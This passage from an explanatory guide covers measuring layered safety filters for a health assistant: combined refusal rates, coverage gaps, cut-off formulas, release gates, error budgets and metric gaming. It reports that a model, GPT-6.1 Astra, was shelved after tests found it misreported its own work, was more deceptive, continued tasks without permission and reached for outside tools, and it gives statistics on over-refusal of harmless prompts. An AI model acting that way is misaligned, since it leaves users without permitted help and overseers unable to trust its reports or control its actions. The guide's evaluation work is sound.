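share unanswered = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)(1 − *f*₃),

which is close to *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ when the rates are small. Suppose that the input filter wrongly stops 1% of allowed conversations, the model 0.44% and the output filter 0.5%. Then about 1.9% of the 998,000 allowed conversations, or some 19,000 a week, go without an answer. Nobody who looks at one layer's report would see a figure above 1%.

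The same sum applies within a layer. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each designed to detect a particular harm. Ten classifiers that each wrongly flag a different 0.1% of traffic would together wrongly flag 1%.

Overlap between layers helps here, although it hurts with harmful requests. If all three layers block the same questions about dangerous doses, the total could be as low as the input filter's 1%, or 9,980 conversations. The formula gives the correct total if each layer's rate is measured on the requests that reach it. Rates from separate tests will overstate the total when the layers block the same requests.

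They can also understate it, because layers affect one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the prompts between them. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they produced refusals that neither produced separately. These are extreme rates from an old model and difficult prompts, but separate tests of any product would miss the same kind of interaction.

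Adding a layer doesn't always visibly reduce performance. *The Price of Safety* (2026) combined two defences against attackers who plant false memories in an AI agent, and the combination was no less accurate on harmless conversations than one defence alone. The first defence blocked only three turns in each run, so the two had little chance to interact. According to the paper, they might do so on traffic that triggers them more often.

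### Requests that skip a layer

Miss rates describe only the requests that a layer checks. Over all traffic,

overall recall = recall on checked requests × share of forbidden requests that the filter checks.

If a filter checks 95% of traffic and forbidden requests are spread evenly across all traffic, even a perfect filter can't exceed 95% recall. If the unchecked 5% of traffic contains 20% of the forbidden requests, the ceiling falls to 80%. An uneven spread is quite likely once people discover which route has no filter.

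Gaps that affect several layers at once are worse. Suppose that 5% of traffic bypasses both the input and output filters, including 100 of the 2,000 forbidden requests. The model answers 20 of those 100, which is already more than the 16 leaks predicted from separate tests for the entire product. The other 1,900 requests produce about 67 leaks, so the total rises from 70 to about 87.

Forgotten routes and settings cause such gaps in practice, and so can a filter that fails to respond. MuleSoft documents a "fail open" option for one filtering service. With this option on, traffic continues unchecked if the filter fails or exceeds a time limit, which is five seconds by default. With it off, the product rejects the request, so an outage blocks harmless requests. If long conversations time out most often, coverage will be lowest where a user has had the most opportunity to build up an attack.

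### Measuring the conditional rates

The team needs one log entry per request that links every layer's verdict to what the user saw. A verdict must be blank only when the layer did not run. If the log records "no flag" for both a pass and a missing check, the team can't see gaps in coverage.

Each entry should also record "sent for review" as a separate value. In Yang's study, one judge's miss rate was 1.4% if these cases counted as caught and 9.8% if they did not, and the choice reversed five conclusions. The entry should also give the model version that actually responded. In 50 of the study's 112 batches for one judge, that was not the version requested, and in 36 of those the version field was the only sign of the change.

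When the input filter blocks a request, the model and the output filter never receive it, so live logs can't show whether either would have stopped it. The offline run that measures how many harmful answers the input filter prevents can provide this information if it includes the output filter.

The team can try a new filter on live traffic in a shadow deployment, where it flags conversations without blocking them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this "detect mode". The team should look at what the new filter flags among conversations that all the existing layers passed. Suppose it flags 400 of these in a week, and reviewers find that 14 contain harmful answers. Switching it on would cut the leaks from 70 to 56 and wrongly stop 386 conversations. The existing filters must keep blocking during the trial, or it will expose users to harm.

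Comparing two detectors' flags isn't enough to tell how many forbidden requests both missed. Suppose the input filter catches 1,800 forbidden requests, a second detector catches 1,600, and both catch 1,500. If their errors were independent, the input filter's recall would be 1,500 / 1,600, or 93.75%. That implies 1,920 forbidden requests in total, of which both missed 20. If the actual total is 2,000, both missed 100. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that such estimates fail when models share errors. People therefore still have to label a sample of the traffic that every layer passed.

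The last method is to send test prompts through the complete product. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, give a useful example of how to report the results. They put a decision model called Jev in front of a very small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and had Jev also check the answers to prompts of intermediate risk. They counted how many of the 970 prompts stopped at each stage.

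| Outcome | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked at input | 661 | 1 |
| Refused by the model | 12 | 3 |
| Blocked at output | 7 | 6 |
| Answered | 40 | 240 |
| Total | 720 | 250 |

The model answered 73% of the harmful prompts without a filter and 80% of those that got past the input filter (47 of 59), so the conditional rate was somewhat higher here too. The output check examined only 36 of those 47 answers, because prompts with low risk scores skipped it, and it stopped 7. It also blocked 6 good answers, which raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1.6% to 4.0%. In this configuration, the output check was not worth having, because an input filter alone, adjusted to the same 4.0% refusal rate, would have let through about 33 harmful prompts instead of 40.

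The researchers could make that comparison because they had saved one answer to every prompt, including prompts that the input filter would have blocked, and Jev's score for every answer that was not a refusal. The health team can do the same in a test copy of its product. It should also have people read the answers, because in a sample of 40 answers that the unfiltered model gave to harmful prompts, 6 were safe.

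Combining results from separate tests of each safeguard does not replace testing the whole system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their six weaker safeguards as one system, the attacks succeeded on 57% of harmful requests, but when they attacked each safeguard separately, the attacks got past all six on only 47%. Some of that gap may be chance, since an attack that fails once against one safeguard might succeed on another run, and a single failure removes the request from the 47%. Whatever the cause, combining the separate results made the system look safer than it was.

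Whole-product tests need many prompts. With 500 forbidden prompts in the same mix as live traffic, the health team would expect 17 or 18 leaks, and the 95% interval for the leak rate per forbidden request would be about 2% to 5.5%. Only about 25 harmful drafts would reach the output filter, too few to measure its miss rate well. The team could get more cases by including more disguised prompts, but it would then have to weight the results to match live traffic. If half the prompts were disguised, 8.7% would leak, compared with 3.5% in live traffic.

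### Diagnosing a change

Comparing layers can narrow down the cause of a change. Before using the table below, the team should confirm that the judge, rubric and coverage have not changed.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Input recall is steady, but user complaints rise | Wrong answers to allowed questions, or an easier way to complain | Sort complaints by subject and compare the answers with the database |
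| Each layer's test results are steady, but leaks rise | More disguised requests in live traffic, or a new attack that defeats several layers | Replay the leaked requests through each layer and count them by type |
| Input recall improves, but leaks do not fall | The filter now catches requests that later layers already stopped | Run the newly caught requests through the later layers offline |
| The output filter blocks more, while input flags are steady | The model complies more often, or the output filter has become more sensitive | Label a sample of blocked answers and rerun fixed prompts on the old and new models |
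| The output filter's live recall falls after an earlier layer improves | Easy cases no longer reach it | Test it on a fixed set of harmful answers |
| Flags from both filters fall on the same day | An unfiltered route, timeouts or a logging fault | Compare verdicts with requests on every route, and send a planted test message |
| Each layer's false-positive rate is steady, but more allowed requests go unanswered | Less overlap between the layers, or an interaction between them | Send allowed prompts through the whole product and record where each one stops |
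| Flags fall only on questions that use a database page | The added text pushes the filter towards "safe" | Run the filter with and without the page |

She et al. found that the harmless documents that lowered the filters' recall also reduced their false alarms on harmless queries. A team trying to reduce over-blocking might therefore see fewer flags after a database update and assume that its work had succeeded. The team could rerun the forbidden prompts with the new pages attached to check whether recall had fallen as well.

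## Setting a threshold for each metric

No one can judge whether a leak rate of 70 per million conversations is acceptable without first deciding how many leaks are too many. A threshold is that limit, expressed as a number and tied to an action. People use "threshold" to mean four different things, and a team that confuses them can spend weeks tuning a filter when it needs a rule for launches.

### Cut-offs, gates, alarm limits and budgets

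The examples in this table are invented.

| Threshold | What the team compares with it | What happens beyond it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off score | The score of one request or answer | Software blocks or flags it | Block requests that score above 0.83 |
| Release gate | A new version's test results | The version does not launch | At most 50 leaks per million conversations |
| Alarm limit | The current value of a live metric | A named person acts | 190 complaints in a week |
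| Error budget | The running total of failures in a period | An agreed response begins | 200 leaks in four weeks |

The cut-off is a setting inside the product, and the other three are rules for people. Moving the cut-off changes both the leak rate and the number of patients who get no answer, so the team should set its gate before it tunes the filter. If it tunes the filter first, it tends to set the gate at whatever level the filter already achieves.

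An alarm limit has to allow for ordinary variation. The assistant receives about 150 complaints a week. If they arrive independently, the standard deviation of the weekly count is √150, or about 12, and chance alone would produce 190 or more about once in 1,000 weeks. Real complaints come in clusters, such as after a news story, so the team should check how often a limit of 190 would have set off the alarm in past weeks. Even if each metric caused a false alarm only once in 1,000 weeks, forty metrics would together cause one about every six months.

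### Five ways to choose a number

| Method | What it assumes | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | The team can estimate how often a failure injures someone | The service's leaders, with clinicians and patients |
| Relative cost of errors | Scores are true probabilities, and both errors fit on one scale of cost | Clinicians and patients set the costs, and engineers supply the probabilities |
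| Previous version or rival | The reference was acceptable | Someone whose targets do not depend on the launch |
| Review capacity | Cases beyond capacity are safe to leave | The head of clinical safety, who can ask for more staff |
| Legal duty | The law covers the harm in question | Lawyers, for the minimum only |

The *tolerable harm* method works backwards from an acceptable number of injuries to a threshold. Suppose the health service will accept at most five injuries a year from leaks, and clinicians estimate that one leak in 500 injures someone. That allows 2,500 leaks a year. With 52 million conversations a year, the limit is about 48 leaks per million conversations, which the service might round to 50. Google's separate risk analysis for launch targets uses this method.

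The estimate of one in 500 is the weakest part of this calculation. If the true rate is one in 100, a limit of 50 per million would allow 26 injuries a year. Leaders may also be reluctant to approve a limit described as "five injuries", but any leak limit above zero allows some injuries, even if nobody states the number.

*Review capacity* is easier to measure but is a weaker guide to risk. If reviewers can handle 1,000 flagged conversations a week, the team can set the cut-off so that the filter sends them the 1,000 with the highest scores. Even if all of those contained forbidden requests, reviewers would see only half of the week's 2,000 forbidden requests. If the number of forbidden requests doubled, the cut-off would rise and the queue would stay the same length. The team can check for missed cases by looking at the lowest-scoring conversations that reviewers read. If many of those are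 harmful, many of the unread ones just below them probably are too.

*Legal duty* sets a minimum. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's law on frontier models and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI treats its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond current legal requirements, as the foundation. The health team can take some deadlines straight from the law, such as the GDPR's 72 hours for reporting a data breach, but none of the reporting laws sets an acceptable number of wrong doses per million answers.

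### The cost rule

When the team knows the relative cost of the two errors, it can derive a cut-off. Let *p* be the probability that a request is forbidden, C_fn the cost of letting a forbidden request through (a false negative) and C_fp the cost of blocking an allowed one (a false positive). Letting the request through has an expected cost of *p* × C_fn, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fp. Blocking is cheaper when

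(1 − *p*) × C_fp < *p* × C_fn.

Adding *p* × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < *p* × (C_fp + C_fn), so the filter should block when

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, the cut-off is a 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, probability that a request is forbidden. Of every 100 requests at the cut-off, the filter blocks 99 harmless ones to stop one forbidden one. Precision across all blocked requests is higher, because most forbidden requests score well above the cut-off.

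The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a cut-off the implied harm of one error relative to the other. Many filters come with a cut-off of 50%, which implies that a miss and a wrong block are equally bad, a view that few people who run a health service would openly endorse.

A filter's score is often not the probability that the rule needs. Suppose the developer calibrated the score on equal numbers of forbidden and allowed requests, so that half of the requests with a score of 0.5 were forbidden. On live traffic, forbidden requests make up 0.2% of the total, and the odds shrink accordingly:

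live odds = score / (1 − score) × 0.002 / 0.998.

A request that scores 0.5 then has a 0.2% chance of being forbidden, and the 1% cut-off corresponds to a score of about 0.83. Setting the filter's threshold to 0.01 instead would block requests with as little as a 1 in 50,000 chance of being forbidden. The conversion assumes that the forbidden and allowed requests in the calibration set resemble their live counterparts. Reviewers can test this by labelling 1,000 live requests that score close to 0.83 and checking whether about 10 are forbidden.

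The harm from a miss also depends on the later layers. In the invented week, 35% of the forbidden requests that pass the input filter end in a harmful answer. If one harmful answer is as bad as 283 wrong blocks, a miss is as bad as 0.35 × 283, or about 99, wrong blocks. If a better model cut the 35% to 10%, a miss would be as bad as about 28 wrong blocks, and the cut-off would rise to 3.4%. The input filter could then block fewer patients, but only if the team adjusted it when upgrading the model.

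A filter may also be able to send a request to a slower second check. Suppose this check is always right, but its delay does half as much harm as a wrong block. If a miss is still 99 times as harmful as a wrong block, the check does less expected harm than passing the request when 99*p* > 0.5, and less than blocking it when 1 − *p* > 0.5. The filter should therefore pass requests with *p* below about 0.5%, send those between 0.5% and 50% to the second check, and block the rest. No real check is always right, so the range sent to it would be narrower in practice.

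The 99 is the hardest input to set, because a parent turned away at night and a person who receives a suicide method are hard to compare on one scale. The team can instead ask clinicians and patients which of two hypothetical weeks they would prefer, one with 10 more harmful answers or one with 3,000 more people turned away, and vary the numbers until the group is undecided. If members disagree widely, the team should check whether the cut-off changes much over the range of their answers.

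### How the Jev study chose its cut-offs

The November 2026 study of the decision model Jev, whose whole-product results showed where prompts stopped, also illustrates how to choose a threshold. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 720 harmful prompts (520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest) and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. The table covers the version with only an input filter.

| How they chose the cut-off | Cut-off | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
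|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Preset | 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| At most 10% of harmless prompts refused, tuned on all prompts | 0.51 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| At most 4% refused, tuned on all prompts | 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| At most 10% refused, tuned on 60% of prompts and tested on the other 40% | 0.44 | 2.8% | 14.0% |

The last row is the only one in which the researchers tested a tuned cut-off on prompts they had not used to choose it. The filter refused 14 of the 100 held-out harmless prompts, which exceeded its 10% limit. The excess may be chance, since a filter with a true refusal rate of 10% would refuse at least 14 about 12% of the time. But a cut-off chosen because it just meets a limit on one set of prompts will often exceed that limit on the next, because its result on the first set was partly luck. If the health team needs to stay below 10%, it could tune to 7%,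 and it should judge the result only on fresh prompts.

The researchers also tuned a more complex version, with two cut-offs for the prompt and one for the answer. On all the prompts, at a 4% refusal rate, it answered 3.9% of the harmful ones, compared with 4.6% for the input filter alone. When they tuned it on 60% of the prompts, the best settings never used the output check. Three cut-offs are easier to overfit to one data set than a single cut-off is.

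The pooled figures hide a large difference between the two sources of harmful prompts. At 0.765, the product answered 14.5% of the harmful prompts from XSTest but fewer than 1% of those from AdvBench, which Jev recognised with an average score of 0.98. Tuned on AdvBench alone, almost any cut-off would have looked safe. (Some of these answers were harmless, as the earlier sample showed.)

The health team also can't simply copy 0.50 or 0.765, because the better threshold depends on its traffic. Moving from 0.50 to 0.765 let through 2.2 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and refused 6.8 points fewer of the harmless ones. With 2,000 forbidden requests a week, the product would answer about 44 more of them at 0.765. If only the 2% of allowed conversations that resemble forbidden ones behave like XSTest, it would also refuse about 1,360 fewer allowed conversations, or 31 for each extra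 miss. Since one miss counts as much as 99 wrong blocks, the stricter 0.50 is better in that case. If every allowed conversation behaved like XSTest, the product would avoid over 1,500 wrong blocks for each extra miss, and 0.765 would be much better. The team can find out which case applies by checking a sample of its own blocked requests, but not from the benchmark.

### Limits relative to another system

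When nobody can say how much harm is tolerable, a team can ask for a product to be no worse than something that already exists. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, grades chatbots this way in its AILuminate test. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The grades depend on how the share of violating responses compares with that reference:

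| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of responses |

Buyers can understand these grades at once, as intended, but four of the five depend on how a product compares with other models. If the reference breaks the standard in 4% of responses, "Good" covers 2% to 6%, and if it does so in 0.4%, "Good" covers 0.2% to 0.6%. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports this relative grading among the limitations that MLCommons acknowledged, along with the first version's restriction to English and to single exchanges. When small open models improve and the reference is updated, an unchanged product can drop a grade.

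Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit. The other grades depend on the ratio to a reference rate, so a product could qualify for two grades if the reference rate were low enough. With a reference rate of 0.1%, a product at 0.08% would be "Good" by the ratio and "Excellent" by the fixed limit. The 0.1% is a share of responses to test prompts, not of ordinary conversations.

Basing a threshold on a rival's product is riskier, because one company's lapse can loosen every company's limit. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its framework for responding to catastrophic risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. The argument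 for such a clause assumes that a second dangerous model adds little risk once an equally dangerous one is available, which is doubtful if the second is cheaper, easier to use or has many more users.

The health team can avoid most of these problems by comparing a new version with its current one, using the same prompts and the same judge. It still needs evidence from another method that the current version is acceptable.

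### How much evidence a gate needs

If the threshold is 50 leaks per million conversations, showing that the product meets it takes 60,000 random conversations without a leak (3 / 0.00005, by the rule of three). Reading them at three minutes each would take 3,000 hours.

A version with a true rate of 25 per million, half the limit, would probably still fail this test. Reviewers would expect 1.5 leaks in 60,000 conversations, and the chance of finding none would be only 22%. To give such a version about an 80% chance of passing, the team would need 400,000 conversations and a rule that allows up to 12 leaks. A smaller sample is more likely to contain no leaks, so a gate that requires zero leaks should also specify the sample size.

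Using test prompts makes the sample size manageable. The product handles 2,000 forbidden requests per million conversations, so 50 leaks per million conversations equals a leak rate of 2.5% on forbidden requests. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 2.5% takes 3 / 0.025, or 120, forbidden prompts without a leak. The fairer version of the test uses 800 prompts and allows up to 12 leaks. Both tests assume that the prompts are as hard as live requests, with the same share of disguised ones, and that the figure of 2,000 is right, since leaks per million conversations rise with the number of forbidden requests.

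Comparing two versions takes more cases than people expect. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of cases per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a 2% violation rate from a 3% one, the team needs 7.85 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800, cases per version. With 500 cases per version, it would detect the difference only about one time in six.

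Running the same prompts through both versions can considerably reduce the number of prompts needed, because only those on which the versions differ help show which version fails more often. If the new version alone fails on 1.5% of prompts and the old one alone on 0.5%, about 1,600 prompts are enough to detect the difference.

A release gate that blocks a new version only if it is significantly worse favours small tests, which rarely find significant differences. It is safer to require evidence that the new version is at most one percentage point worse. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference must then be below one point, so a team that tests too little will fail the gate. If the two versions are equally good and disagree on 2% of prompts, testing about 1,200 prompts gives an 80% chance of passing.

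### GPT-6.1 Astra

Gates can stop a release, even one that is close and commercially important. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but had fallen short on staying within scope and authorisation and on how it told users about its work.

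The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. The model also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach outside tools when that could be unsafe. The comparison with the predecessor suggests that an earlier version was at least part of the baseline.

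The two results may be connected, since a model trained to give up less easily could also carry on past the limits of its task. This is a good reason to set a separate gate for each behaviour, because an average could have hidden the trade-off.

Jain's statement doesn't give the limit or the model's score, so outsiders can't tell how far the model missed the limit, or whether the company set it before seeing the results. The decision also doesn't show that the model caused harm. OpenAI had separately disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites in unintended ways, but IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the reports don't link those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra.

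A launch gate also comes late if staff have been using the model for months. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that could block the earlier GPT-6 Astra before internal use. Jain, too, distinguished safety inside the company from the "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. The health team could likewise set one gate before its own clinicians try a new version on patients' questions and a stricter one before the public does.

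### Spending an error budget

An error budget comes from reliability engineering, where teams accept some downtime and slow their releases when they have used it up. The assistant handles 4,000,000 conversations in four weeks, so the gate of 50 leaks per million gives a budget of 200 leaks for that period. At the current 70 leaks a week, or 10 a day, the budget runs out on day 20, and the agreed response begins eight days before the period ends. For the health team, this might mean no new features, a stricter input filter and all available engineers working on the leaks.

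A sudden fault that caused 20 leaks an hour would use up the budget in 10 hours, so the team also needs an alarm on the hourly rate of leaks. The budget is better suited to slow problems, which never trigger the alarm but add up.

Grafana Labs' *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?*, from September 2026, proposes applying this idea to the behaviour of AI agents. A judge scores conversations on a few separate behaviours, such as whether answers stick to the supplied material, whether the agent did what the user asked, and whether its replies are toxic. The team turns each score into a pass or a fail, for example by counting four or five out of five as a pass, and gives each behaviour its own budget. The article's argument against blending the scores into one is sound. However, Grafana Labs sells the monitoring software it recommends for the job, so the article is a vendor's proposal,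 not independent evidence that budgets make products safer.

Separating failures by behaviour is not enough, however, because one behaviour can include both trivial and fatal failures. Suppose that 2 of the assistant's 70 weekly leaks are at level 4, the most severe. If the team eliminated both, the shared budget would last 20.6 days instead of 20, a change too small to notice. A month with 199 minor leaks and one leak of a suicide method would be within budget. A manager with 30 leaks to spare on the last day might also approve a risky update.

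Level 4 failures therefore need their own rule, under which each one starts an investigation. The team may still expect some of these failures. If there are two a week and the staff can't manage two investigations a week, that is a reason to question whether the service should be running.

Another weakness of budgets for rare harms is that the health team has to estimate its leaks from a sample. Software teams rarely have this problem because a server's downtime is easy to count. The stratified sample put leaks in the highest-scoring group at 60 a week, but the number could be anywhere from 22 to 130. At those rates, a budget of 200 would last between 11 days and nine weeks, even ignoring leaks in the rest of the traffic. The team could start the response too late or for no reason. It can reduce the problem by pooling several weeks of samples, and it can rely more on budgets for frequent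 events, such as allowed requests that go unanswered.

The team should also decide whether the budget grows with traffic. If conversations double, a fixed budget of 200 leaks requires the leak rate to halve, while a budget that grows with traffic rises to 400. Engineers will find the growing budget fairer, but it allows twice as many patients to get a harmful answer.

### Thresholds for the health assistant

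This table gives one threshold per layer. All the numbers are invented for illustration, and another service could reasonably choose others.

| Layer | Threshold | Kind | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Block a request with more than a 1% probability of being forbidden | Cut-off | Clinicians and patients judge a miss to be 99 times as costly as a wrong block |
| Model behaviour | A new version may answer at most 1 percentage point more forbidden prompts, and refuse at most 1 point more allowed ones, than the current version | Release gate | The current version is the reference, and limiting both errors prevents the team from trading one for the other |
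| Output | 200 leaks below level 4 in four weeks, with an investigation of every level 4 leak | Error budget | The service accepts about five injuries a year, and one leak in 500 is likely to injure someone |
| User impact | Clinicians read the 200 user histories with the highest distress scores each week | Cut-off | The clinicians have time for 200 |
| Operations | The head of clinical safety gets a call when a possible data breach has waited 24 hours for a decision | Alarm limit | The GDPR allows 72 hours from awareness, and preparing a report takes time |

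The threshold for user impact is the weakest of these, because clinicians would read the histories of at most a fifth of the assistant's roughly 1,000 distressed users each week. Writing the reason for the threshold next to it at least makes this gap visible and helps the head of clinical safety argue for hiring more clinicians.

The assistant leaks about 70 times a week, so it will use up the output budget of 200 in the first period. If the team needs time to improve, it is more honest to keep the budget at 200, record that the product is over its limit, and set a deadline for complying than to start with a budget of 300, which the team could meet.

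### Gaming the target

People who have to meet a number will find ways to do so, some of which do nothing for safety. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. This can happen without dishonesty. For example, a filter's recall on known attacks rises simply because developers train it on those attacks.

Repeated testing is the least visible way to pass a gate without improving the product. Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of passing a version whose true rate is exactly at the limit. If the team makes trivial changes and tests ten times on new samples, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The team should therefore log every run, including those it abandoned, and require an explanation of the changes before each new attempt.

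| How people can meet the target without improving safety | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Train on the gate's prompts | Keep the prompts secret from developers and replace them regularly |
| Refuse more of everything | Set a limit on over-refusal in the same gate |
| Switch to a more lenient judge | Run the old and new judges on the same answers before changing |
| Leave out unclear cases | Count them as failures until someone resolves them |
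| Close cases quickly without reading them | Have a second reviewer check a random sample of closed cases |
| Downgrade severity from level 4 to level 3 | Require a clinician outside the team to approve each downgrade |

AILuminate uses the first of these remedies. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that the tested models get no advance knowledge of the questions or of the models that judge the answers. The questions become less secret with use, because developers learn something about them from each result. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are any good, so someone independent of both the developers and the test's authors should be able to inspect them.

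### Quiet loosening of limits

A limit can also loosen gradually even when every version meets its target. In the example, the gate for model behaviour lets each version answer up to one percentage point more of the forbidden prompts than the previous version. If five versions in a row use the full allowance, all five pass, but the rate rises from 8% to 13%. The team should also compare each new version with a fixed baseline, such as the version that clinicians first approved.

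Alarm limits usually drift because an alarm goes off every night for harmless reasons and someone raises the limit to stop it. It is better to find out why the alarm is wrong, since a limit raised far enough to stop the false alarms may also stop the true ones. Exceptions also loosen limits, because after a version launches "just this once" with 60 leaks per million, 60 looks normal at the next meeting.

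Loosening a threshold can be the right decision. When Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier on Fable 5, people with ordinary questions about their symptoms got answers again. Companies also tighten thresholds. OpenAI strengthened its alignment thresholds and paused some of its training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. But when a threshold changes without explanation, nobody can tell whether the reason was new evidence or a deadline.

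The health team can require a dated note for any change to a limit, its definition or the way the team measures it. The note should give the old and new values, the evidence, and the name of an approver who is not responsible for the launch date. The team should write the note before seeing results for the version under test, and report results against both the old and new limits for the next two or three releases. Exceptions should expire on a fixed date, after which the old limit applies unless someone argues for a new one.
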